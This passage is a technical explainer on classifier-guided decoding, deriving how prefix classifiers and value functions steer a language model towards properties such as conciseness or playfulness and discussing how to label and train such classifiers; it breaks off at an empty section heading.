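# Classifiers that score unfinished language-model output: how to train them and steer with them

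## Predicting how an unfinished answer will turn out

Classifier-guided decoding controls what a language model writes as it writes. "Decoding" means turning a model's probabilities into text. A second model, usually much smaller, reads the unfinished answer and estimates how the finished one will turn out, such as whether it will be safe or concise. That estimate changes which words come next, without changing the large model's weights. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides methods of control into those that act during training, such as fine-tuning, and those that act once the model is in use, such as prompting and classifier guidance. "Classifier" is a loose term here, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, applies it to anything outside the language model that can score text, including a reward model or an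 API.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, say "all", and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, giving "the" 0.77. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end.

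The *base model* is the language model that writes the answer. The *prefix* is the part of the answer written so far, from its first token to the current one. (Jurafsky and Martin use the word more broadly, for everything the model has read, prompt included.)

The network computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results add up to 1. Steering code usually adds the logarithm of some factor to a token's logit, which has the same effect as multiplying the token's probability by that factor and rescaling.

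A *preference class* is a label for the kind of answer a user wants. *CLIPer* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses six: elementary-level, PhD-level, concise, verbose, playful and harsh. A *prefix classifier* takes the prompt and the answer so far (the prefix) and estimates, for each class, the probability that the finished answer will belong to it.

### The text so far and the finished text

Steering requires predicting whether a text will be concise once it is finished, which is different from judging whether it is concise so far.

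Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue and wants a short answer. The base model has written "The sky looks blue", and two likely next tokens are "because" and "for". "Because" usually leads to a sentence about scattered light, while "for" tends to lead to "for several reasons" and then a list. A classifier that judges only how short the text is so far gives both five-word fragments the same score, so multiplying each token's probability by its score and rescaling leaves the probabilities unchanged. By the time the classifier can detect that the answer is long, the list is already there and no later token can remove it.

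Some properties are permanent once they appear. If an unfinished answer already contains a slur, the finished answer will too, so checking the text so far is enough. Before a slur appears, the classifier has to predict whether one will.

Yang and Klein (2021) built their method, *FUDGE*, on this distinction. When they steered a model towards the topic of space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on their list of space words, but the phrase leads easily to "Earth", which was. In another test, the model had to complete a line of verse with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have put the rhyme on the eighth, and the steered model wrote "pretty" first. These single samples illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it works.

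Descriptions of these systems can blur the difference between judging the text so far and predicting the finished answer. Su and colleagues' classifier learns to predict whether the finished answer will be, say, funny, because their training procedure gives every prefix the finished answer's label. They describe it, however, as estimating how likely the text so far "can be classified as" funny.

### From Bayes' rule to a steering rule

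Let $y_{<t}$ be the prefix, $v$ a candidate next token and $c$ the class the user wants. Everything below also depends on the prompt, which the notation omits. The target is $P(v \mid y_{<t}, c)$, the base model's next-token distribution conditional on the finished answer being in class $c$.

By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P(v \mid y_{<t}, c) = \frac{P(v, c \mid y_{<t})}{P(c \mid y_{<t})}.$$

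The chain rule splits the numerator into the probability of the token and the probability of the class given that token:

$$P(v, c \mid y_{<t}) = P(v \mid y_{<t})\, P(c \mid y_{<t}, v).$$

Substituting gives

$$P(v \mid y_{<t}, c) = \frac{P(v \mid y_{<t})\, P(c \mid y_{<t}, v)}{P(c \mid y_{<t})}.$$

The denominator does not contain $v$. It is the same for every candidate, so it only rescales, and

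$$P(v \mid y_{<t}, c) \propto P(v \mid y_{<t})\; P(c \mid y_{<t}, v).$$

The base model already computes the first factor. The second is the prefix classifier's prediction after appending $v$. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (2026) applies the same rule outside prose, to a model that generates chemical reactions token by token. The classifier again has to score the complete reaction from a partial sequence.

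Here is the sky example with invented numbers and only three candidates.

| Next token | Base model's probability | P(concise) after this token | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| because | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| for | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| to | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

"For" remains possible because some answers continue "for one simple reason" and stop. The products add up to 0.40, the denominator from the derivation. This is the chance that the answer ends up concise if the base model continues it.

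If the classifier were exact, repeating this step to the end of the answer would give the same distribution as rejection sampling, which lets the base model write many complete answers and discards those outside the class. Yang and Klein point out that rejection sampling can be very inefficient. It needs two and a half attempts on average if 40 per cent of answers fall in the class, but ten thousand if only one in ten thousand does. Steering token by token avoids these repeated attempts, but because real classifiers are approximate, it does not guarantee that every answer lands in the class.

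### Why the second factor is hard to compute

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, write the second factor out in full. Let $z$ stand for a possible remainder of the answer. Then

$$P(c \mid y_{<t}, v) = \sum_{z} P(c \mid y_{<t}, v, z)\; P(z \mid y_{<t}, v),$$

a sum over every way the base model could finish. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and only 20 tokens left to write, there are about $10^{90}$ of them.

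Every method approximates the sum over possible continuations. One approach samples a few continuations and averages their scores, which is slow and gives noisy estimates when the property is rare. Another trains a prefix classifier to predict the result directly. Weng and colleagues instead replace the base model, in this sum only, with a hidden Markov model, a far simpler statistical model of text for which the sum is quick to compute exactly. This requires the score of the finished text to take a simple form too, a product of one weight per token.

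They avoid trained classifiers because predicting the end of a text from its beginning requires a classifier to implicitly work out how the text is likely to continue, and they consider that ability hard to train reliably. The objection is serious, but their alternative mostly moves the error elsewhere. The sum is exact for the hidden Markov model's continuations, which differ slightly from the base model's.

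### Value

Reinforcement learning has its own name for the quantity in question. A *reward model* is a model trained on human or AI judgements to give a finished answer a numerical score. The most common type learns from pairs of answers and, as the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts it, predicts the probability that a text resembles the preferred side of those comparisons. The *value* of a prefix is the average final score of the answers that the base model would write from there. In the notation of Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, slightly simplified,

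$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim \text{base model}}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ the prefix including its latest token, $y$ the finished answer and $r$ its score.

Now let the score be a yes or a no, 1 if the answer belongs to the class and 0 if it does not. The average of ones and zeros is the proportion of ones:

$$V = 1 \cdot P(r = 1 \mid x, y_{\le t}) + 0 \cdot P(r = 0 \mid x, y_{\le t}) = P(r = 1 \mid x, y_{\le t}).$$

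*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to treat a safety classifier as a value function. For yes/no outcomes the two are the same, provided that the classifier's probabilities refer to answers the base model finishes by itself.

The same quantity appears in statistics. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate averages over a model's output, such as how often it writes something harmful, from as few samples as possible. Their "oracle potential" of a prefix is the prefix's value, and they prove that anyone who knew it exactly could estimate the average without sampling error. They treat it as generally intractable and learn approximations from samples.

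The value of an unfinished answer equals the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the table, both are 0.40 for "The sky looks blue". Mudgal and colleagues conclude that, without steering, value stays the same on average from one token to the next. All of the improvement from steering therefore comes from departing from the base model's probabilities.

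The prediction assumes that the base model writes the rest of the answer. In the table, "for" has a 0.20 chance of leading to a concise answer without further steering. The chance would be higher if steering continued, but the Bayes derivation requires the 0.20 figure because it describes the base model's own answers.

*Cross-entropy*, the usual training loss for a classifier, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over examples. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.6 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. For steered text, we also need *KL divergence*, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. *Definitions*, an appendix to the same online textbook, defines it as the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with the average taken over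 the first distribution. For the steered and original columns of the table, it is 0.13. These amounts add up over a complete answer, and Mudgal and colleagues compare only totals below 10, because beyond that a steered model shows clear signs of overfitting to its score.

### Why not write a prompt or fine-tune?

The easiest way to get a concise answer is to ask for one. With a base model of 7 billion parameters, Su and colleagues' classifier won only about 53 per cent of comparisons against a plain instruction in the prompt, and larger models may well follow such instructions better. But each of their six preferences fits into a sentence, so the comparison leaves out preferences that nobody can state, where a classifier ought to help most.

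That case seems to be common. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that many preferences become visible only when a user sees a first answer and asks for changes, and that a written summary of those requests may capture only part of what the user keeps asking for. It also notes that a terse question does not imply a wish for a terse answer. Models also have trouble inferring such preferences from past conversations. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), leading models reached 48.9 per cent accuracy when a user's unstated preferences matched a stereotype and 33.0 per cent when they ran against it. The best of those models included GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which are now a year old, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

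All of this supports the premise more than it supports a prefix classifier as the remedy. A prefix classifier still needs labelled answers, and when nobody can state the preference, the labels have to come from the answers a user accepted or rejected. Wang and colleagues shift the model's internal activations in a direction computed from past revisions, without using a classifier.

The main argument against fine-tuning is the number of models it can require. If users can switch each of $d$ preferences on or off, a separate model for each combination means $2^d$ models, or 64 for six preferences and 1,024 for ten. Su and colleagues' six preferences form three opposed pairs, and since nobody wants an answer both concise and verbose, only 27 combinations are sensible, but the number still grows exponentially. Earlier methods reduced this to one fine-tuned model per preference. A prefix classifier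 leaves the large model unchanged and handles a combination by multiplying the probabilities of its classes, which is valid if the preferences are roughly independent. Su and colleagues list the amount of training as constant however many preferences there are, which slightly understates it because each new class needs its own examples.

### Origins

The idea predates the work usually treated as its starting point. In *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) trained a function to predict properties of a finished output, such as its length or translation quality, from a prefix, and added the prediction to each candidate token's score. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) brought attribute classifiers to large pretrained models, steering the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 with classifiers as small as a thousand parameters per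 attribute. They combined the classifier and GPT-2 using the same Bayes formula, but scored the text generated so far and used gradients to alter GPT-2's hidden state. In 2021 Yang and Klein instead predicted the attributes of the finished text and dropped the gradients, so their method needed only the base model's output probabilities. In work that first appeared in October 2023, Mudgal and colleagues recast the predictor as a value function and proved that, under regularity conditions, Yang and Klein's style of training leads to the same solution if the training answers come from the base model. Su and colleagues' 2026 classifier covers several preference classes at once, whereas Yang and Klein trained a separate yes/no predictor for each attribute.

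## Choosing what the score predicts and labelling examples

The steering rule multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the base model's finished answer will belong to the desired class. Several published systems predict something else, and this affects which tokens they favour.

### What the score can predict

Su and colleagues train one classifier that divides its probability among six mutually exclusive classes, so the six numbers for any prefix add up to 1. For their verse task, Yang and Klein instead used three separate yes/no predictors to estimate whether the finished line would keep its metre, whether it would rhyme, and whether it would end a sentence. Because the predictors are separate, all three probabilities can be high at once.

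Mudgal and colleagues predict value, the average final score, which suits properties that come in degrees. When they steer towards long answers, the score is $\log(T/1024)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. For helpfulness and harmlessness, their score is the logarithm of a probability, and averaging logarithms gives rare failures far more weight than averaging the probabilities would. Suppose nine in ten continuations of a prefix have a 0.99 probability of being acceptable and the rest have a 0.001 probability. The average probability is 0.89, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.50. That may be desirable for safety, but the result is no longer the class probability in Bayes' rule.

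A score can also give the chance of beating another answer. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations*, wanted to combine reward models for different preferences, and those models can use different scales. If conciseness scores run from 0 to 1 and humour scores from −20 to 20, humour decides almost every sum. They therefore compared each answer $y$ with a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

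$$P(y \text{ beats } y_{\text{ref}}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Every preference now has a score between 0 and 1, although a reward model with widely spread scores still produces more extreme probabilities. If the reference is very weak, nearly every answer beats it, so the score cannot separate good answers from better ones.

The last option is to predict the best score that the unfinished output can still reach. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that a prefix should get the score of the best finished answer that begins with it, even if the base model would rarely write that answer.

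### The average and the best

Suppose finished answers score between 0 and 1 for playfulness. After prefix A, the base model's answer scores 0.9 one time in ten and 0.2 otherwise. After prefix B, its answer always scores 0.5.

| What the score predicts | Prefix A | Prefix B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 0.27 | 0.50 | B |
| Best score still reachable | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| Yes/no: chance of scoring at least 0.4 | 0.10 | 1.00 | B |
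| Yes/no: chance of scoring at least 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.00 | A |
| Chance of beating an answer from the other prefix | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |

The two yes/no rows differ only in where the labeller draws the line between playful and not playful, and moving that line reverses the choice. Comparing against a reference answer has a similar effect if the higher score always wins. B then beats a reference scoring 0.4 every time and never beats one scoring 0.6. The Bradley–Terry formula is less abrupt because it treats a narrow defeat as nearly a draw. Against the 0.6 reference, it gives A an average of 0.42 and B 0.48.

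With exclusive classes, the probability of "playful" doesn't depend on the playfulness scores alone. If B's answers are even more concise than they are playful, a labeller who must choose one class labels them concise, and B's probability of "playful" falls to zero.

For a system that samples once and returns the result, B is the better choice, since the user gets 0.5 on average instead of 0.27. Search changes this. If the system draws $n$ answers after A and keeps the best, the expected score is

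$$0.9 - 0.7 \times 0.9^{n}.$$

The formula gives 0.49 for five answers, 0.53 for six and 0.81 for twenty. A overtakes B at six answers if the system can reliably recognise the good answer when it appears. The best reachable score is the limit of the formula as the number of answers grows.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction formally. Ranking prefixes by expected score is optimal when the system commits to one prefix and returns a single continuation. When the system collects several answers and chooses among them, a prefix's value depends on the answers already collected. If the system already has an answer scoring 0.5, another from B adds nothing, while one from A adds 0.4 one time in ten, or 0.04 on average.

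Rashid and colleagues argue that a classifier should predict the best score still reachable from an unfinished answer, rather than the average score of the base model's completions. In their example, the best answer to a prompt scores 6, but after its opening the base model is equally likely to write that answer or one scoring −6. Another opening always leads to an answer scoring 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so a classifier that predicts the average favours the second opening, which can never lead to the best answer. They conclude that the target should not depend on the base model at all, because steering is supposed to improve the base model.

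The argument works for a system that will reliably find the 6. A system that samples once and follows that advice gets −6 half the time. Steered writing falls between the two, because steering continues after the chosen token and makes the 6 more likely without guaranteeing it. The best reachable score also distinguishes poorly between prefixes early in an answer, when almost all of them can still lead to an excellent answer by an unlikely route. For example, a correction can follow a wrong first step. The average score, or its yes/no version, is therefore the better-founded target for steering that returns one answer.

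### When a user wants two things at once

Exclusive classes cause trouble when someone asks for an answer that is both concise and playful. Su and colleagues multiply the two class probabilities. If the probabilities of all the classes add up to 1 and "concise" has probability $p$, "playful" can have at most $1-p$, so

$$P(\text{concise}) \times P(\text{playful}) \le p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

An answer that is perfectly concise and perfectly playful therefore gets at most 0.25, and with three preferences the maximum is 1/27, or about 0.04. The competition between classes causes the damage. A low maximum would be harmless by itself, because rescaling removes any factor that all the candidate tokens share.

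Suppose the classifier gives the classes "concise" and "playful" a probability of 0.5 each. A candidate token doubles the evidence for "playful" and leaves the evidence for "concise" unchanged. The weights become 0.5 for "concise" and 1.0 for "playful", which rescale to 0.33 and 0.67 so that they sum to 1. The product of the two probabilities falls from 0.25 to 0.22, even though the token made the answer more playful and no less concise. With separate yes/no predictors, the same token might leave "concise" at 0.9 and double the odds of "playful", raising its probability from 0.40 to 0.57. The product then rises from 0.36 to 0.51.

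Multiplying requires the preferences to be independent. To check this, Su and colleagues generated text for each preference, scored every text on all six preferences with a reward model, and correlated the scores. Opposites such as concise and verbose had strongly negative correlations, while preferences from different pairs usually had low ones. This is reasonable evidence that a text can be both concise and playful, but the classifier's exclusive labels still rule out that combination.

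A second problem is that none of the six classes describes an ordinary answer, so the classifier has to divide its probability among six styles that may all fit badly. The starting probabilities are also wrong. With equal numbers of training examples per class, a well-fitted classifier gives "harsh" a probability of about 0.17 before the first token, even if the base model would write a harsh answer only once in a thousand attempts.

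Adding a class for the base model's ordinary answers would help with both problems. By Bayes' rule, the ratio between a style's probability and the plain class's probability is

$$\frac{P(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(\text{plain} \mid x, y_{\le t})} \propto \frac{P(y_{\le t} \mid x, c)}{P(y_{\le t} \mid x, \text{plain})},$$

which measures how much more typical the prefix is of the style than of ordinary writing. The other classes cancel out of this ratio, so evidence for "playful" no longer reduces the score for "concise".

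Separate yes/no labels are simpler, and they also let each predictor learn its attribute from text that lacks the others. Yang and Klein trained their three verse predictors on 10 million samples from GPT2-Medium, which contained essentially no correct couplets. Yet 44 per cent of the steered lines passed all three tests, against none without steering and 21 per cent for a fine-tuned model. Multiplying the predictors' probabilities still assumes that the attributes are roughly independent. If jokes tend to lengthen answers, the product overstates the chance of getting an answer that is both funny and short.

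For Su and colleagues' six preferences, one compromise would be to make a single prediction for each opposed pair, with a "neither" option, because the two preferences in a pair exclude each other.

### Why a reward model for finished answers is not enough

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on finished answers may give prefixes arbitrary scores. The shortcut of running an existing reward model on prefixes, as the earlier steering method ARGS does, can therefore be unreliable.

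The usual training data are pairs of finished answers, a winner $y^w$ and a loser $y^l$, and the loss is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big)\right].$$

If $r$ minimises this loss, so does any function $r'$ that equals $r$ on every finished answer, whatever values $r'$ takes on unfinished ones, because the loss contains only finished answers. Such an $r'$ can be defined because finished answers end with a special token that prefixes lack, so no sequence is both. Training therefore does not determine the scores of prefixes.

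In the published proof, an answer's score is the sum of one contribution per token, and the data determine only the total. In the paper's extreme example, every contribution except the last is zero. Steering with that reward model would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged until the final token.

The theorem assumes a model that can give any text any score. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so its scores for prefixes may carry some information even though it wasn't trained to score prefixes. Experiments are needed to measure how much.

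In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven ordinary reward models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Given two finished answers, the models picked the preferred one 84 to 94 per cent of the time. Given only the first half of each answer, they did so 48 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. The two largest models did best, at 60 per cent, which suggests that size helps only a little. No model could be perfect on first halves, because the first half does not determine how an answer ends. But when Nikulkov trained models of the same sizes to predict the final score from every position, they reached 58 to 89 per cent on first halves, so the first halves contained information that the ordinary models had missed.

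*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. The scores of prefixes matched the final preference 57 per cent of the time after 5 tokens and 60 per cent after 50. The first figure is unsurprising, since five tokens reveal little about an answer, but the second is more worrying.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) offers contrary evidence. On 50 prompts from the same dataset, one ordinary reward model's scores for partial answers had a correlation with its scores for the finished answers of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. Part of that rise is automatic, because a longer partial answer shares more of its text with the finished one. Correlations across prompts can also arise because some prompts get low scores whatever the answer. Steering, however, requires ranking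 continuations of the same prompt, which often differ by a single token.

When a reward model scores text token by token, the point where the text stops can affect the score more than the content does. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out that the score also depends on how well formed the text is, so a promising partial answer can score badly because it breaks off in the middle of a word. An ordinary reward model may therefore be usable for comparing long blocks that end cleanly, but it is poorly suited to choosing the next token.

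### Building the training set

Su and colleagues' data are a useful worked case because every step involves a choice that affects what the classifier learns. For each prompt and each of the six preferences, they proceeded as follows:

1. They added an instruction to the prompt, such as one asking for a concise response.
2. Tulu-7B, their base model, wrote 16 answers.
3. A reward model ranked the 16 answers on that preference.
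4. They kept the top answer and labelled it with the preference.

Each prompt produces 96 answers, of which six become training examples. The instructions and the reward model come from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The prompts come from GPT4-Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. A classifier with 160 million parameters then learns to predict the label from the prompt and each prefix of the answer.

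The score is an average over possible endings, so it depends on where those endings come from. Nikulkov notes that a model trained on a fixed dataset learns what tends to follow a prefix in that dataset. If the examples come from a more verbose model, the classifier will learn that "The sky looks blue for" nearly always leads to a long list, even if the base model often stops after one reason. Training on *rollouts*, which are answers sampled from the base model, avoids this bias.

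Each new base model needs new rollouts, which is why Rashid and colleagues used existing preference data in 2024. A mismatch between the training text and the base model may sometimes be tolerable, since Mudgal and colleagues report that their scorer also improved a base model that was not used in training. They also describe a loss that works with text from other sources, because it takes the next-token probabilities from the base model.

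Su and colleagues' rollouts come from the right model, but it was instructed to produce each class. The "concise" examples are concise because the model was told to be brief, so the classifier learns to recognise which instruction produced a text rather than to predict how an uninstructed answer will end. However, instructions make rare classes practical to collect. If one ordinary answer in a thousand is harsh, collecting a thousand harsh examples without instructions takes about a million rollouts. A sensible mixture would include both instructed and uninstructed answers, and the uninstructed ones would also supply the missing plain text. The instruction must be left out of the classifier's input, because the classifier could read the label straight from it.

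Labelling examples with a rule is quick and consistent, but the rule can be narrower than the property it stands for. Yang and Klein's checker for metre, rhyme and sentence endings passed only 45 per cent of Shakespeare's couplets. A predictor trained on such labels learns to predict what the checker accepts rather than what counts as verse.

A reward model can label properties that no simple rule captures, but its errors carry over into the labels. Su and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and one of their comparisons illustrates it. On one set of test prompts, their steered answers beat those of fine-tuned models 79 per cent of the time when the labelling reward model was the judge, but 40 per cent of the time when GPT-4o-mini was.

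Jang and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human labellers, asking it which of two answers better fitted one preference at a time. Hariri and colleagues note that AI judges are known to favour longer answers and to be swayed by the order in which they see them. The bias towards length is a particular problem when the label is "concise". GPT-4 and people also disagreed about Jang and colleagues' finished systems. Putting the preferences in the prompt won 52 per cent of comparisons on average with GPT-4 as judge and 45 per cent with crowdworkers. These are older models, and current judges may agree with people more closely.

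People are the most direct source of labels for human preferences, but collecting their judgments is slow and expensive, and they find unfinished texts hard to compare. The practical solution is to have people judge finished answers, then copy each answer's label to all of its prefixes. Some safety systems instead mark the token where harm begins, which is useful for stopping an answer early.

A label copied from a finished answer to its prefixes can look wrong for an individual prefix. Xie and colleagues compared copied preferences with the verdicts of AI judges that saw only the prefixes, and the two agreed less than 45 per cent of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65 per cent at 50. They treat the disagreement as a defect and discard prefixes where a reference reward model disagrees with the copied label. But a judge that sees only a prefix tends to assess the text so far, whereas the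 copied label records how the answer ended. Discarding these prefixes risks removing cases where the classifier needs to predict what follows, such as a harmless-looking "for" that leads to a long list.

The main weakness of a copied label is noise. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats a prefix's chance of success as a hidden quantity that can only be estimated from a limited number of sampled continuations. With eight continuations of prefix A, there is a 43 per cent chance that none reaches the 0.9 answer. A copied label reflects only one continuation, so the classifier has to average over many similar prefixes to learn the probability.

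That average reflects how often each ending appears in the data. In 2024, Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pairs of prefixes with copied labels learns the chance that one prefix's finished answer beats the other's in the dataset. Their 2025 paper shows how this can mislead. An excellent answer beats a middling one, and the middling one beats two poor answers that share the excellent answer's opening. That shared opening has won only one comparison out of three, so the model ranks it below the middling answer's opening. The average should reflect such counts when the answers are rollouts from the base model, but in a set of comparisons assembled for another purpose, the counts may reflect only how someone chose the pairs.

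Keeping the highest-scoring of sixteen answers to each prompt avoids comparing scores between prompts, which a single cut-off would require. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. A score of 2 may therefore be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Keeping exactly one answer per prompt and preference also keeps the classes the same size.

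Keeping only the best of 16 answers has disadvantages. If all 16 attempts at a playful explanation of a tax form are dull, the least dull one is still labelled "playful". Selection also favours answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. If it scores answers as funnier when they have more exclamation marks, the selected answers will contain more of them than the other 15 do. And because only strong examples are kept, the training data contains few of the half-hearted answers that the classifier will have to score during steering. Keeping the best of 16 can shift the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of up to 1.84, according to a standard formula that Mudgal and colleagues use.

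Jang and colleagues ran into a related problem with their reward model. It was less robust when they trained it only on pairs of answers written to satisfy the preference, so they added a neutral answer and a negative one for each prompt. Su and colleagues do not train their classifier on plain answers, although the reward model could easily label some. It could compare each answer with an uninstructed answer to the same prompt, once for each preference, much as Zhou and colleagues compare with a reference. Each answer would then have six separate yes/no labels, so a concise joke could count as both concise and playful.

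Using the same prompts for every class helps prevent a classifier from identifying the class by its prompts or subject matter. Suppose the concise examples all answer arithmetic questions and the playful ones all answer requests for party ideas. A classifier can then identify the class before the answer begins. It would be accurate on similar test data but nearly useless for steering, because every candidate token would get almost the same score. It might also learn to associate numbers with concision and balloons with playfulness, and push the answer towards a different subject.

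Using every prompt once for each class prevents the classifier from learning to predict the label from the prompt. With six classes, each prompt appears equally often with each label, so the classifier has to read the answer to do better than a one-in-six guess. If some prompts are missing from some classes, perhaps because a filter rejects every playful answer about illness, the classifier can again use the prompt to predict the label. A simple check is to train a second classifier on the prompts alone. Its accuracy on new prompts should be about 17 per cent, and anything clearly higher means that the subject of the question helps predict the label.

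## Training every position on the finished answer's label

An ordinary text classifier reads a complete answer and predicts its class at the last token, and training applies cross-entropy to that one prediction. A left-to-right transformer also produces a prediction at every earlier position from the text up to that point, and steering relies on these earlier predictions. A last-token loss trains them only indirectly. The network learns to compute activations at earlier positions that help the final prediction, but the loss doesn't include the predictions made at those positions.

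Rashid and colleagues, whose theorem covers the pairwise version of this problem, also tested for the problem with two human judges. They took 40 pairs of summaries, cut three quarters of the pairs to 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their length, and asked the judges which summary in each pair looked more promising. An ordinary reward model's rankings matched the judges' choices on 80 per cent of the complete pairs but on only 43 to 50 per cent of the shortened ones, no better than guessing. This is weak evidence by itself because there were only about ten pairs at each length, but Nikulkov's much larger test gave similar figures.

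Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much training at every position helps guidance. They trained two scorers of 1.5 billion parameters on the same collection of maths solutions. The first was a pairwise reward model trained only on finished solutions, and the second predicted at every position whether the solution would be correct. Each scorer then guided a small reasoning model through competition problems by choosing between blocks of 4,096 tokens. Accuracy was 42.3 per cent with the first scorer and 45.7 per cent with the second. Most of that gap was already there without guidance, when the scorers only weighted votes among finished solutions and accuracy was 40.6 per cent with the first and 43.2 with the second. Guidance added 1.7 points with the first scorer and 2.5 with the second.

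### The loss and its minimiser

The *final-label loss* gives every position its own term. In Su and colleagues' form it is

$$L = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_N}{N}, \qquad \ell_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{t=1}^{n_j} -\log p\big(c_j \mid x_j,\, y_{j,\le t}\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of training answers, $\ell_j$ the loss of answer $j$, $n_j$ its length in tokens and $c_j$ its class. Suppose a three-token answer is concise, and the classifier gives "concise" probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 after the first, second and third tokens. The three losses are 1.20, 0.69 and 0.22, and the answer contributes their average, 0.71. A left-to-right network computes all three predictions in one pass, so the extra terms cost almost nothing.

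Each term pushes the prediction towards a definite label, even where the prefix leaves the outcome open, but other training answers with the same opening push the other way. Take one prefix, and let $f_c$ be the share of the training answers beginning with it that belong to class $c$. For now, suppose that these answers are all equally long. If the classifier predicts $q_c$, its average loss at this prefix is

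$$-\sum_c f_c \log q_c = -\sum_c f_c \log f_c + \sum_c f_c \log\frac{f_c}{q_c}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the classifier. The second is the KL divergence between the true shares and the predicted ones, which is zero when $q_c = f_c$ and positive otherwise. The best prediction is therefore the class frequency among the training answers that share the prefix. If ten answers begin "The sky looks blue" and four of them are concise, predicting 0.4 gives the minimum loss of 0.67, while predicting 0.9 gives 1.42.

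When the training answers are rollouts from the base model, this frequency approaches the prefix's value as the data grow. Wang and colleagues justify using every position by arguing that the model writes one token at a time, so the rest of an answer is a sample of how the model continues from each prefix. They report that using every position was important for performance. But a 500-token answer still supplies only one label for its 500 training terms, so if that label is wrong, all 500 terms are wrong.

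A prefix of more than a few dozen tokens usually occurs in only one training answer, so its class frequency is 0 or 1. A network that memorised these frequencies would minimise the training loss but be useless on new prefixes. To predict well on those, the network has to treat similar prefixes alike, so loss on held-out prompts is a better measure of the classifier than training loss.

Branching the data also helps. Wang and colleagues collected 14 solutions to each problem from models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, cut each solution at four random places, and had the 1.5-billion model finish from every cut. This gave 56 labelled endings per problem, many of which share a beginning. The loss covers only the part written after the cut, because the text following any earlier position comes partly from another model and so would not show how well the 1.5-billion model finishes from there.

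The resulting scorer predicts whether that small model will succeed. It beat plain majority voting by 6.0 points when it guided the same model, 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter model. The number of sampled solutions also fell from 256 to 64 across these tests, so the mismatch between the scorer and the larger models may not explain the whole drop.

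If a prefix contains no evidence about six equally common classes, the best prediction is 1/6 for each, and the lowest possible loss is

$$-\sum_{c=1}^{6}\tfrac{1}{6}\ln\tfrac{1}{6} = \ln 6 \approx 1.79.$$

A loss near 1.79 at the first few tokens is therefore no sign of failure, but a loss above it at any position means that the classifier does worse than a uniform guess. Plotting the loss by position is useful because an average hides these differences. For example, a classifier with a loss of 1.79 over the first tenth of each answer and 0.3 over the rest averages 0.45. Su and colleagues report accuracy by class instead. Accuracy on the hardest class, "playful", was above 0.5, compared with 0.17 for guessing. A classifier with a billion parameters did no better than their 160-million-parameter one, as one would expect if most of the remaining error comes from answers whose endings can't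 be predicted from the prefix.

### Short answers and long answers

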